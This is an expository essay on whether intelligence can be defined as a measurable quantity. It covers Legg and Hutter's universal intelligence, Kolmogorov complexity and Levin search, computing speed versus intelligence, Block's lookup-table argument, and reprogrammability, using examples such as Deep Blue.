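# Defining Intelligence as a Measurable Quantity

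## What would a precise definition of intelligence have to do?

In everyday speech, intelligence is the capacity to learn, reason, solve problems and cope with new situations. Psychologists have used roughly modern tests of it since 1905, when Alfred Binet produced his test for French schoolchildren. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have looked for a version of the concept that would cover animals and machines as well as people. Both groups tend to treat intelligence as a quantity that one mind can have more of than another, but they have never agreed on what that quantity is, and some of them doubt that there is only one.

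Most people still rank minds despite the doubt. Teachers and employers do it, and almost anyone would call a dog more intelligent than a goldfish. In a *Nature* commentary that Daily Nous covered in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a group of academics judged current AI systems to be generally intelligent while conceding that no single test could settle the matter.

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some 70 definitions: 18 from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, a machine learning theorist, thought most of the definitions overlap. As they read them, intelligence belongs to an individual dealing with an environment, has to do with succeeding at something, and involves adapting to new objectives and surroundings.

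But definitions with overlapping words can still rank people in opposite orders. The psychologist H. Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and V. A. C. Henmon as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". A quick six-year-old probably ranks above her grandfather on Woodrow's definition, but she ranks below him on the second half of Henmon's. In *Universal Intelligence*, the longer paper in which they construct a formal measure, Legg and Hutter (2007) use the example of a child and an adult to present this difference as a basic split in the field.

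A more recent survey similarly found that researchers could agree on criteria of intelligence and still disagree about which systems were intelligent. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, offered researchers in machine learning, linguistics, neuroscience and other fields ten possible criteria. Of the 303 who finished, 86% picked generalization, 83% picked adaptability and 83% picked reasoning, which is high agreement for this subject. Yet only 29% considered the language models of winter 2024–25 intelligent, and respondents whose own goal was to build intelligent systems were more likely to do so.

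### Crisp definitions and useful vague words

A *crisp* definition determines a system's score, or its rank against other systems, without further judgment by the person applying it. "The ability to understand and learn well" is not crisp, because two people can agree on every fact about a chimpanzee and still disagree about whether it understands well.

Temperature is an example of a vague concept that became a measurable quantity. People had the word "warm", then the comparison "warmer than", and eventually degrees on a scale. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap saw the same path from category to ranking to number in many scientific concepts, and he called the deliberate replacement of an inexact concept by a more exact one *explication*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains that he did not think every vague concept needed explication, because some are already exact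 enough for their purpose. "Warm" is exact enough for deciding whether to take a coat, and "intelligent" is exact enough for a school report. It is less obviously exact enough for claims about amounts, such as the claim that a machine could become ten times as intelligent as any human, or that each generation of machines will build a more intelligent one.

The most encouraging precedent is from 1936, when Alan Turing took the loose idea of a procedure that a clerk could carry out by fixed rules and defined it exactly, as whatever a certain idealised machine can compute. Other mathematicians started from quite different formal models and arrived at the same class of problems, which is a large part of why people trust the definition. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, call this a rare and unusually successful case. The concept they study,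 *feasible* computation, has been harder to make precise. Specialists in one branch of computer science count even reading the whole input as infeasible, while those in most other branches take that step for granted. Ladha and colleagues suspect that most intuitive concepts are like feasibility, so that making them exact means sharpening one use of a word at the expense of others. If intelligence is among them, several precise definitions might each be sound and still conflict.

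Crispness is also easy to achieve on its own. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres. Anyone's intelligence could then be measured with a stopwatch, but nobody would accept the definition.

### Why a definition is not a test

A definition specifies what the quantity is, while a test is a procedure for estimating it. Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference with randomness, which has an exact mathematical definition. Roughly, an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s is random in Per Martin-Löf's sense if it contains no regularity that a computer program could use to shorten it.

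No finite set of checks can confirm that a sequence meets this definition. A statistician can count the 0s and 1s, look for repeated blocks and run a hundred subtler checks, and still miss a deeper pattern. The binary digits of pi, for example, pass the usual statistical checks for randomness, although a short program can generate them. If randomness were defined as passing those checks, pi would count as random, and so would any patterned sequence designed to pass them. Legg and Hutter conclude that it is better to define the concept as strongly and cleanly as possible, accept that nobody can measure it perfectly, and work on better tests.

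The psychologist Edwin Boring took the opposite course in 1923, when he defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure. This was more sensible than its reputation suggests, because scores on different mental tests rise and fall together across people, so the tests measure something stable. Boring also offered the definition only as a narrow starting point until science allowed a wider one. For machines, though, it fails in the same way that a checklist fails for randomness. As Chen points out, engineers have already written programs specifically to solve IQ-test problems, and such a program could get a high score while being useless at everything else. The definition also provides no score for an infant, a cat or a person who cannot read.

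The comparison with randomness is imperfect, however, because mathematicians already trust their definition of randomness. When the digits of pi pass the checks, mathematicians can blame the checks. Nobody has that confidence in a definition of intelligence, so if a formal definition ranks two systems one way and a sensible test ranks them the other way, either the definition or the test could be wrong.

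### What a good definition should satisfy

Legg and Hutter drew up a list of properties by which to compare tests and definitions of machine intelligence.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Valid | It captures intelligence, and not a related quantity or only a part |
| Informative | It gives a number, or a set of numbers, on an absolute scale |
| Wide range | It covers very low intelligence up to superhuman intelligence |
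| General | It applies to anything from a fly to a learning algorithm |
| Dynamic | It takes direct account of learning and adapting over time |
| Unbiased | It favours no particular culture or species |
| Fundamental | It needs no revision as technology and knowledge change |
| Formal | It leaves no room for misinterpretation, ideally because it is mathematics |
| Objective | It does not rest on the opinions of human judges |
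| Fully defined | It has no parts that someone must still fill in |
| Universal | It does not take human beings as the standard |
| Practical | A tester can apply it quickly and automatically |

The Turing test, though famous, fails to meet many of these requirements. A machine passes if judges who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a person. The result is a pass or a fail, so the test cannot rank two machines that both fail. The result also depends on who the judges are. In at least one contest, judges took a human for a machine, and one explained that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Because the standard is human, a machine does better if it adds typing errors and delays its answers to arithmetic questions.

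IQ scores have a different defect. They place a person relative to other people, with the average set at 100. That works tolerably well for a population that changes slowly, but it would work badly for machines, because some may outperform others by orders of magnitude and the average would move whenever someone released a better one. This is why Legg and Hutter want an absolute scale.

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, distinguishes in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) between a dictionary definition, which summarises how people use a word, and a working definition, which states how a researcher intends to use it. A survey can settle a dictionary definition. Wang judges working definitions by four criteria that Carnap set out when trying to define probability: similarity to the ordinary concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

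Similarity means that the definition must fit the central cases. It must apply to a normal human being and must not rule out animal or machine intelligence by definition, but it should not be so broad that a program for sorting lists qualifies. It need not match ordinary usage everywhere. Zoologists, for example, departed from ordinary usage when they stopped counting whales as fish, and this improved the concept.

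Exactness rules out definitions that rely on undefined words such as "mind" or "thinking". Fruitfulness concerns what people can do with the concept. Wang wants a definition to guide the building of a system, and Carnap wanted one that could be used in general laws. Fruitfulness is the criterion most likely to expose a bad definition that looks scientific. Chen recounts Carnap's observation that psychologists sometimes defined a quantity by describing a test exactly, found no laws connecting it with anything else, and eventually dropped it. Simplicity matters least, and is mostly used to choose between definitions that meet the other criteria equally well.

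The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a vague concept with an exact one changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap replied that many of the original problems came from the vagueness. Strawson's objection keeps some force for intelligence, because a theorem about agents that score high on a formal measure does not yet prove anything about beings that are intelligent in the ordinary sense. Extending the theorem to them depends on the measure's similarity to the ordinary concept, and similarity is the one criterion that mathematics cannot establish.

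### Where the demands conflict

No definition is likely to meet all of these criteria well, because improving it on one often makes it worse on another. Chen imagines defining intelligence as the speed at which a system solves 1,000 mathematical equations. This definition is exact, simple and easy to apply, but it achieves this by leaving out most of what people mean by the word.

Generality and practicality conflict in much the same way. If intelligence is the ability to do well in every kind of situation, the definition covers infinitely many situations, but a tester has time for only a few hundred. Legg and Hutter choose generality and admit that their measure cannot be computed, while Boring chose practicality. The randomness argument supports Legg and Hutter's choice, but only for someone who wants to know what intelligence is. A company deciding which of two systems to buy has good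 reason to prefer the test.

Avoiding bias is even harder. Combining many performances into one number requires deciding how much each counts, and cultures differ in the abilities they value. Leaving out the human point of view does not obviously help, since humans supply nearly all the clear cases for checking the result. Legg and Hutter call the weighting of different areas a fundamental problem of human intelligence testing and warn that it will come up again in their formal definition.

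Wang accepts that the criteria conflict and describes the final choice as a sort of weighted sum in which each researcher sets the weights subjectively. A definition can therefore be exact even though the decision to adopt it is subjective. In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020), Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, applied Wang's criteria to Wang's own definition of intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. He found that a reader needs two and a half pages of explanation to know what the phrase covers, and counted that as a failure of exactness. He also questioned the wish for a single definition, arguing that a field can investigate intelligence from several sides and that narrow definitions tend to exclude people.

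### Whether to define it first

Some researchers think a precise definition can wait. Luke Muehlhauser made this case in *What is Intelligence?* (2013), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Citing Bertrand Russell, he argued that precision comes at the end of an inquiry. Mathematicians, for example, used numbers for millennia before set theory provided a proper definition of number in the twentieth century.

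Muehlhauser's main example is the self-driving car. People have used the idea loosely since the 1930s, and it was never clear what would qualify. One candidate was a car that followed a buried cable. Another was a modified 1955 Studebaker that braked for obstacles but could steer itself only through turns programmed in advance. A third was the 1995 Navlab car, which drove itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States. Engineers made progress without settling the question. Muehlhauser therefore proposed a rough working definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many environments, divided by the resources used, and readily called it imprecise.

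The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued in a talk that people can see AI systems improving without a definition of intelligence, just as the Wright brothers never had to define flying. Anyone could see that their machines stayed up longer in 1905 than in 1903, and arguing over whether this was real flight would not have helped them. John Vastola reports this argument in his blog post *What is intelligence?* (2025) and finds it reasonable as far as it goes. He still thinks the word is worth defining, because the attempt makes people say what they are looking for and helps separate questions they can investigate from ones they can only argue about. He thinks the definition has to be useful but need not be perfectly precise.

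Vastola also argues against defining intelligence by a threshold. Even when the outcome is all-or-nothing, as in beating a video game, performance varies by degree in the chance of winning, the score, and the number of levels cleared. He accepts that if intelligence is a matter of degree, bacteria have a little of it.

The examples of cars and aeroplanes show that work can start with a vague word, but they prove less than they seem to. The Wrights did not need a definition of flight because they could measure minutes in the air and miles covered, and nobody disputed that more of either was better. Muehlhauser himself notes that car engineers could measure accident rates and the share of time a car ran unassisted. These precise measures served the purpose that a definition might otherwise have served. The dispute is over whether intelligence has a comparable measure. An argument that depends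 on *how much* intelligence a system has will at some point need something more precise than a vague word.

### The tools

The more formal proposals share some machinery, most of it simple in outline.

An **agent** is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The **environment** is whatever the agent interacts with. After each action, the environment returns a new observation and a **reward**, a number that shows how well the agent is doing, and the agent acts again. An agent's **policy** is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on everything that has happened so far. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester cannot explain the goal to a dog, or to most machines, but can reward it for doing the right thing.

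They illustrate the loop with a game. The environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins, so the reward is $1, and a wrong guess wins nothing. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the policy "always guess 1" earns 50 cents a round on average, and "always guess 2" earns 25. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, "always guess 1" drops to 18 cents (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and "always guess 2" rises to 81 (0.9 × 0.9). A player who counts the heads and adjusts will eventually do well with either pair of coins, and people have that sort of flexibility in mind when they call a player intelligent.

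Even when rewards are specified, "doing better" is not yet precise. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then gets 1.0 in every later round. After 100 rounds, their totals are about 90 and 36. They draw level at round 640, and the explorer leads from then on. To determine which agent is doing better, we have to decide how much future rewards count.

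The remaining tools measure simplicity. A **universal Turing machine** is an idealised computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory. "Any program" includes programs that imitate other computers, much as a laptop running an emulator can play the games of an old console. The **Kolmogorov complexity** of an object, written *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some chosen universal machine, the **reference machine**. In symbols, with *U* for the reference machine and ℓ(*p*) for the length of program *p*:

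K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

A program that produces a string of a trillion 0s might need only a few hundred bits, because it just has to print 0 a trillion times, and writing the number one trillion in binary takes 40 bits. But nearly every long random string, such as a record of a trillion coin flips, has no description much shorter than itself. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

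*K* is exactly defined, but there is no general method for calculating it. Finding a program that prints a string shows that the string's complexity is at most that program's length. Showing that no shorter program exists would require knowing what every shorter program eventually prints, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Nobody can therefore certify a sequence as random, which is another case where an exact definition does not provide a test.

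The choice of reference machine looks like a loophole, since a short program on one machine may be long on another. The **invariance theorem** limits the damage. Let *V* be a second universal machine. Because *V* is universal, there is a program *q* that makes it imitate *U*. Put *q* in front of any program written for *U*, and *V* will produce the same output. So the complexity of a string on *V* is at most its complexity on *U* plus the length of *q*, and the same reasoning works in the other direction:

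|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The constant *c* depends on the two machines, not on the string. If it is 1,000 bits, it makes no practical difference to a string whose complexity is a trillion bits, but it can easily reverse which of two 50-bit strings counts as simpler. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the reference machine can also reorder agents on their measure, so the measure is precise only once a machine has been chosen.

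There are five main candidates for the quantity to measure. Perhaps the simplest is speed, the amount of computation a system performs per second. Another is how easily someone can reprogram a system to do a different job. The AI researcher François Chollet proposes skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses. A fourth candidate is closeness to an ideal predictor that forecasts by Solomonoff induction, a weighted vote of all programs consistent with the data in which shorter programs count for more. The fifth, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, is an agent's expected reward summed over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more.

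## Is intelligence the speed at which a system computes?

Speed is the easiest of the five candidates to measure. Engineers already rate computers by operations per second, an absolute scale that is not biased towards any species and can be applied roughly to people. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) cites several estimates that put the brain's capacity between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per second. Researchers made these estimates by counting neurons and synapses, by scaling up simulations of small parts of the brain, and by comparing the auditory cortex with speech recognition software.

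Speed also matters a great deal in practice. A mind running 10,000 times faster than a person's would fit nearly 14 months of thought into an hour. Brian Tomasik, writing in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), is sceptical of most arguments for a sudden leap in AI. But he thinks the difference in clock speed between brains and computers is among the strongest grounds for expecting AI progress that looks fast to human observers. If output scaled in proportion to speed, a human-level system running 10,000 times faster would do the work of 10,000 engineers. Even if each advance took such machines decades of subjective time, people would see one advance after another. Tomasik also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that faster minds would produce a single jump in economic output and not necessarily faster growth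 afterwards.

However, this argument starts from a mind that is already at human level and uses speed only as a multiplier. A computer adding zeros in an endless loop performs about as many operations per second as the same computer playing chess, so defining intelligence as operations per second would give both about the same score. That definition is precise, but it isn't what anyone means by intelligence. A defender of speed needs a more careful definition, perhaps that intelligence is the speed of *thinking*, and must then explain what happens to intelligence when the thinking gets faster but no better.

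### Two explosions

Hutter's paper is about that case. He begins with an argument he traces to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of prediction. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are themselves programs running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time the speed would be infinite. Physical limits will almost certainly stop the process earlier, but computing speed could still increase enormously before then.

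Hutter calls a rapid increase in computational resources a *speed explosion*. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond the human level. People often assume that a speed explosion leads to an intelligence explosion. Hutter tests this assumption by imagining a society of people simulated on a computer.

If a computer running a simulated society speeds up, and the extra power is shared evenly between the inhabitants and their surroundings, the inhabitants notice nothing, because their thoughts and clocks speed up together. If they can see the outside world, it appears to slow down, and the people there seem slower but no more stupid. Observers outside at first see the simulated society speed up. They can record it and play the recording in slow motion, though they fall further and further behind. Eventually their equipment cannot keep up, and they might see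 only something like noise, partly because a society that stores its information efficiently will compress it, and perfectly compressed data looks random. Speed has then exploded by anyone's measure, but the inhabitants experience no explosion of intelligence and the observers cannot recognise one.

The slow-motion recording helps separate speed from intelligence. If a person could follow it as easily as a film of ordinary life, the society was merely fast. Hutter's remark that humans are "not faster but more intelligent than dogs" relies on the same distinction. A dog sped up 10,000 times would live twelve years in about ten and a half hours, and a slowed-down recording would presumably show an ordinary dog.

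The separation is less clean when only the agent speeds up and the world around it does not. The agent then has more time to think between one observation and the next, and its decisions should improve. Hutter accepts that this looks like a gain in intelligence, at least to anyone judging by results. He suspects that the gain has a limit, because there is only so much to extract from a fixed amount of information. (Speeding up only the environment has the reverse effect, with better-informed decisions and less thought behind each.)

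The benefit of extra thinking time also depends on the problem. In noughts and crosses, a competent player already plays perfectly, so a machine a million times faster will draw the same games. A chess program could in principle play perfectly by following every line to the end of the game, but that search is far too long for any actual computer, so more speed keeps improving its moves. The benefit depends on the program's method too, since some methods improve steadily with more computation while others level off below the best possible result. Hutter concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, which seems right, but his cases rule out treating them as the same thing.

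### Faster machines and better methods

Making a computer much faster can add little to what it can do. Suppose a computer looks for a program that solves some puzzle by trying every string of *n* bits, and each trial takes one step. There are 2ⁿ strings, so at a billion steps per second the computer can try every string of 46 bits in a day. A computer 1,000 times faster can try every string of 56 bits in a day, because each extra bit doubles the work and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The ten extra bits amount to a little more than one character of text. Trying every string of 100 bits, about a dozen characters, would take the first computer 40 trillion years and the second 40 billion.

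The second calculation compares two ways to alphabetize a million names. A simple method compares every name with every other, which takes about *n*² steps for *n* names, or 10¹² here. Merge sort splits the list in half repeatedly until each piece holds a single name, then merges the pieces in order. The merging takes about 20 rounds of about a million steps each, so the total is roughly *n* log₂ *n* steps, or 2 × 10⁷.

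| | Steps for a million names | Steps per second | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple method, fast machine | 10¹² | 1,000,000,000 | about 17 minutes |
| Merge sort, slow machine | 2 × 10⁷ | 100,000 | about 3 minutes |

The slow machine finishes in a fifth of the time, even though it runs 10,000 times slower. Its advantage grows as the list gets longer, because the ratio between *n*² and *n* log *n* keeps rising. With ten names, the methods differ only by a factor of three, so the faster machine wins easily. The method therefore matters more than raw speed only when the problem is large.

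A defender of speed could reply that merge sort is better because it finishes sooner, so perhaps we should measure the time taken to reach an answer instead of operations per second. *Efficiency Theory* (2011) takes a similar approach, comparing the number of steps an algorithm takes with the number brute force would need. With the simple method as the baseline, merge sort uses one fifty-thousandth of the steps.

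But the two sorting programs produce the same lists. Hutter asks whether the faster of two agents that behave identically is more intelligent. He points out that anyone who denies that faster hardware makes a system more intelligent could say the same about faster software. Before we can measure intelligence by the time taken to answer, we have to show that the resources used to produce an answer matter at all.

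### Does the cost of an answer count?

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that seems to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. Its makers write down, in advance, a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the reply next to it. It could pass a Turing test of that length just by finding entries in a table. Block concluded that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence.

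Nobody could build Block's machine, but his argument needs it only to be logically possible. Legg and Hutter report that people predict English text well enough to encode it in about one bit per character. At that rate, there are around 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, plausible conversations of 1,000 characters (less than a minute and a half of talk), but only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Legg and Hutter judge an agent by how well it succeeds across a wide range of environments, whether it does so with a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They object to definitions that mention efficiency, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, on which intelligence is the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, in achieving goals. Adding resource limits to the definition, they write, is "either superfluous, or wrong". If the limits are unavoidable, every real agent already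 works under them and the definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had resources to spare.

They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They consider efficiency a different quantity from intelligence, but one worth pursuing, and they describe getting the most intelligence out of each unit of computation as a key goal of AI.

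Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whom Tomasik quotes, takes nearly the opposite position. He says that coping with limited time and memory is critical to intelligence, and that without the need for efficiency "AI and AGI are trivial problems" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities like a person's). For example, a student could write a program in an afternoon that plays perfect chess by following every line of play to the end, or one that proves any provable theorem by listing all strings of symbols and checking whether each is a proof. Given unlimited computing power, these programs would equal or beat anything experts have produced. The need to finish in time creates all the difficulty, and all the difference between a good program and a bad one.

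The disagreement depends partly on what is being scored. If it is a physical machine in a world that does not wait for it, Legg and Hutter are right that there is no need to mention resources, because the student's chess program loses on time and Block's table does not exist. But their formal measure scores policies, and their loop of actions and observations has the environment wait for each move. Two agents that make the same moves therefore get the same score, even if one needs a second per move and the other a billion years. Resource limits may be unavoidable in reality, but they do not appear in the formula, so mentioning them would not be superfluous. The rat example counts against dividing an agent's achievements by the size of its brain, but leaves open whether there should be a deadline.

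### Levin's compromise

Kolmogorov complexity ignores cost in the same way, since a program's length is all that matters and it may run for as long as it likes. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced a version that charges for both. If τ(*p*) is the number of steps that program *p* takes, and logarithms are to base 2, then

Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log τ(p) : U(p) = x }

A program of a few hundred bits can print a string of a trillion 0s. Printing it takes at least a trillion steps, and the base-2 logarithm of a trillion is about 40, so Kt is about 40 bits more than the length of the program. Each doubling of the running time adds one bit to Kt.

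That exchange rate comes from a search method that Levin described at the same time. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. *Levin search* runs every program but gives shorter ones more time. In round *k*, each program of length ℓ gets 2^(*k*−ℓ) steps, so a program one bit longer gets half as many. If the programs are encoded suitably, the round takes at most 2^*k* steps in total. Each new round starts the programs again with twice as many steps, and the search stops when a program prints an answer that passes the check (here, 89 and 97).

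A program of length ℓ that needs τ steps will finish in the first round in which 2^(*k*−ℓ) ≥ τ, or equivalently *k* ≥ ℓ + log τ. The total work is therefore within a small factor of 2^ℓ × τ, and Kt minimises the logarithm of that product. As *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes, Kt matters mainly because it gives the difficulty of finding something by universal search.

Suppose a 20-bit program can solve the problem in 1,000 steps. Levin search will need about a billion steps, or one second at a billion steps per second. If the shortest good program has 40 bits and the same running time, the search takes about 13 days, and with 100 bits it takes about 40,000 trillion years. Even so, Levin shows in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026) that trying candidates in order of increasing Kt is the fastest way to solve any search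 problem, within a constant factor. That factor, 2^ℓ, depends on the program and not on the size of the problem, so on large enough problems Levin search takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed by the best specialised method anyone will ever invent.

A computer can also calculate Kt, at least in principle. Once we have a program with a total of 50, any program with a lower total must be shorter than 50 bits and finish in fewer than 2⁵⁰ steps, so there are finitely many to try and we know when to stop each one. Legg and Hutter therefore suggest Kt as a substitute for *K* in a workable test. They remark that people would not normally call a very short program simple if it took an enormous time to run. With Kt, running time affects their measure through the complexity of the environments, but the agent's own computing time remains unlimited.

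Kt does not settle the argument about Block's machine. It counts both program length, which is huge for a lookup table, and running time, which is huge for exhaustive search, but it gives much less weight to running time. A search of 10⁴⁰ steps adds only 133 bits, so a crude program of 1,000 bits that ran that long would total 1,133, while a clever program of 5,000 bits that finished in a second would total over 5,000. Favoring the crude program is correct for someone who starts with nothing, because finding the clever one by Levin search would take far longer than running the crude one. It is absurd for someone who already has the clever program. Because Kt measures how hard an answer is to find from scratch, it is a good measure of problems but a poor measure of the systems that solve them.

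There are also doubts about how relevant Levin search is to intelligence. *The SP theory of intelligence* (2015) objects that Levin search is hard to turn into working models, that it requires well-defined problems when much of human thinking is about ill-defined ones, and that in practice a reasonably good answer is usually enough. We can add that basic Levin search never learns, so it takes as long to solve its thousandth problem as it would have if that problem had come first.

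### Intelligence as time saved

Solomonoff suggested a remedy in the 1980s. Experience can provide shorter ways of writing useful programs, and the search finds shorter programs sooner. Achille and Soatto (2025) build a theory of intelligence on this idea in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. They consider tasks for which a checker is available, such as proving a theorem or writing code that passes a set of tests. A system can always solve such tasks eventually by trying everything, so learning can save time but cannot improve its final accuracy.

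Their main theorem gives the amount. If *D* is the data a system has learned from and *h* is the solution to a new task, the greatest possible speed-up satisfies

log (speed-up) = I(h : D)

where *I*(*h* : *D*) is the *algorithmic mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing *D* shortens the description of *h*. The reasoning is the same as for Levin search. If the data makes the solution ten bits shorter to describe, the search for it becomes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times shorter. A mathematician who has a name for a frequently used inequality can reach a proof that uses it in fewer steps, because one short word has replaced a long derivation. Achille and Soatto note that a ten-bit hint in a request, just a few words, could have the same effect. The thousandfold faster computer in the earlier calculation gained ten bits of reach, so a good hint is worth as much as that computer.

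The theorem also implies that accuracy alone doesn't show how much a system has learned. Suppose a task takes 2⁶⁰ steps by blind search. To solve it with a budget of 2²⁰ steps, a system must have learned at least 40 relevant bits. With 2⁵⁰ steps it needs only 10, and with 2⁶⁰ it needs none, yet all three systems would have perfect accuracy. Achille and Soatto call the last case the *savant* regime, in which a system performs perfectly by brute force, without any insight. They conclude that we should measure intelligent behaviour by the rate of success per unit of time or computation, and that training should penalise slow answers to encourage learning.

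This is a much better proposal than operations per second. It explains why merge sort beats the simple method, gives learning a central place, and measures the difference between insight and brute force. But it fully applies only to problems with a way to check answers. Achille and Soatto admit that most real problems have no checker, and that a system must then also learn what counts as a good answer. Blind search cannot predict next year's harvest, for example, because no guess can be confirmed until next year. For such tasks learning improves accuracy as well as speed, so time to solution measures only part of the gain.

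The measure also has to specify how much a minute is worth relative to a solution. Suppose one system solves 60% of problems and spends a minute on each, while another solves 90% and spends three minutes on each. The first solves more problems per minute. But if a minute is worth less than 0.15 of a solution, the second scores higher after the value of the time is subtracted (at exactly 0.15 they tie, since 0.9 − 3 × 0.15 and 0.6 − 0.15 are both 0.45). Soatto, in *Intelligence isn’t about parameter count. It’s about time*, accepts that no single value for time is correct. The relevant timescale is centuries for some scientific discoveries and milliseconds for automated trading, and he calls intelligence itself subjective and dependent on the environment. Time to solution is therefore a precise measure only after someone has chosen how to value time. The unit is also a choice. *ARC-AGI-3*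 (2026), a test built on a similar idea of efficiency, counts the actions a system takes in an unfamiliar game instead of the seconds, so that people and machines can be compared directly.

Deciding when to start timing is a harder problem. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) holds that a system has a better grasp of a task if it reaches the same performance with less work, and mentions a neural network that plays strong chess without searching through possible moves. The network learned from the values that a conventional chess engine had assigned to moves after long searches. It does little work during a game because the engine did so much beforehand. The network looks highly intelligent if we count only the work during a game, but inefficient if we also count the training, at least until it has played enough games to make the training work per game small.

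Block's table is the extreme case because it finds each answer in a single lookup, so it would outscore any person on time to solution. Achille and Soatto are concerned with tasks that a system has not met before, but the table has an entry for every task. To exclude it, a definition has to penalize size as well as time. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) does this by giving a high score to a system that produces many independent outputs from a short description, and a low score to one that needs a long description for each output. The table scores low on this measure however quickly it answers, but the student's endless chess search scores very high insofar as the score depends only on description length.

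## Is intelligence the ease with which a system can be reprogrammed?

A chess program can only play chess, however fast it runs. Intelligence may have less to do with how quickly a system does one job than with how easily it can take up another. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. If the organisers had changed the rules the day before, Kasparov would probably still have played well, but its engineers would have had to reprogram Deep Blue.

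Deep Blue would have needed new chips to play on a larger board or with a different move for the knight. Each of its 480 chess chips generated moves with an 8 × 8 array of circuits, which Campbell, Hoane and Hsu call "effectively a silicon chessboard" in *Deep Blue* (2001), their account of building the machine. The first version of the chip took three years to design. It recognized about 8,000 features of a position, such as king safety or trapped pieces. The engineers could adjust how much each feature counted, but they could not add new ones to the chip. They had allowed for an external programmable chip that could supply extra features, but they ran out of time to use it.

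It is less certain that Kasparov would have coped. In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Dennett considers former champion Bobby Fischer's proposal to shuffle the back-row pieces before each game, which would make nearly all memorised openings useless. Dennett thinks it "far from clear" whether people or computers would gain, because that depends on which relies more on rote memory. Deep Blue's chips could presumably have played from a shuffled start with little alteration, since they already evaluated any arrangement of pieces. The contrast between Deep Blue and Kasparov is therefore stronger for a change in how the pieces move than for a change in where they start.

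Nobody seems to have formally defined intelligence as ease of reprogramming. Any such definition would have to account for laptops, which can switch from chess to tax returns to weather maps in a few seconds. No person can do that, but someone else has to supply every program the laptop runs. This flexibility is also not hard to build. The logician Martin Davis, in *Universality is Ubiquitous*, points out that a machine needs very few basic operations to be universal, provided it has unlimited memory. As late as 1956, the computer pioneer Howard Aiken wrote that if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to share its basic logic with a machine for department-store bills, it would be the most amazing coincidence he had ever encountered. The two machines do share their basic logic, and the cheap processor in a washing machine shares it too, apart from its limited memory.

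Dennett would add that Kasparov had help too, since players, coaches and books had passed on to him hundreds of thousands of person-years of chess analysis. That is fair, but Kasparov needs only to be told the new rules and can work out for himself how to play well, whereas the laptop needs a method of play, or at least a program that can find one. Programmers have written general game players, which take the rules of an unfamiliar game in a logical notation and play it without further help, but these programs cannot handle anything the notation cannot express.

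### Three costs of a switch

"Easy to reprogram" could mean that the instructions are short, that they take effect quickly, or that the instructor needs little skill. A new card game with these rules illustrates how much the choice matters: "Deal five cards each. Play tricks as in whist, without trumps. Whoever takes the last trick loses." The figures for the laptop and the person are rough guesses.

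| | Length of the instructions | Time until they take effect | Who can give them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who knows whist | 100 characters | a few minutes | anyone who knows the game |
| Laptop | 10,000 characters of code | a second | a programmer |
| Deep Blue's chess chips | a new chip design | a year or more | a team of chip designers |

The person needs the shortest instructions and the least skilled instructor, and the laptop takes the least time. If we count the afternoon the programmer spends writing the code, the person also takes the least time. Deep Blue ranks last on all three measures, although its ordinary processors could run the laptop's program without using the chess chips.

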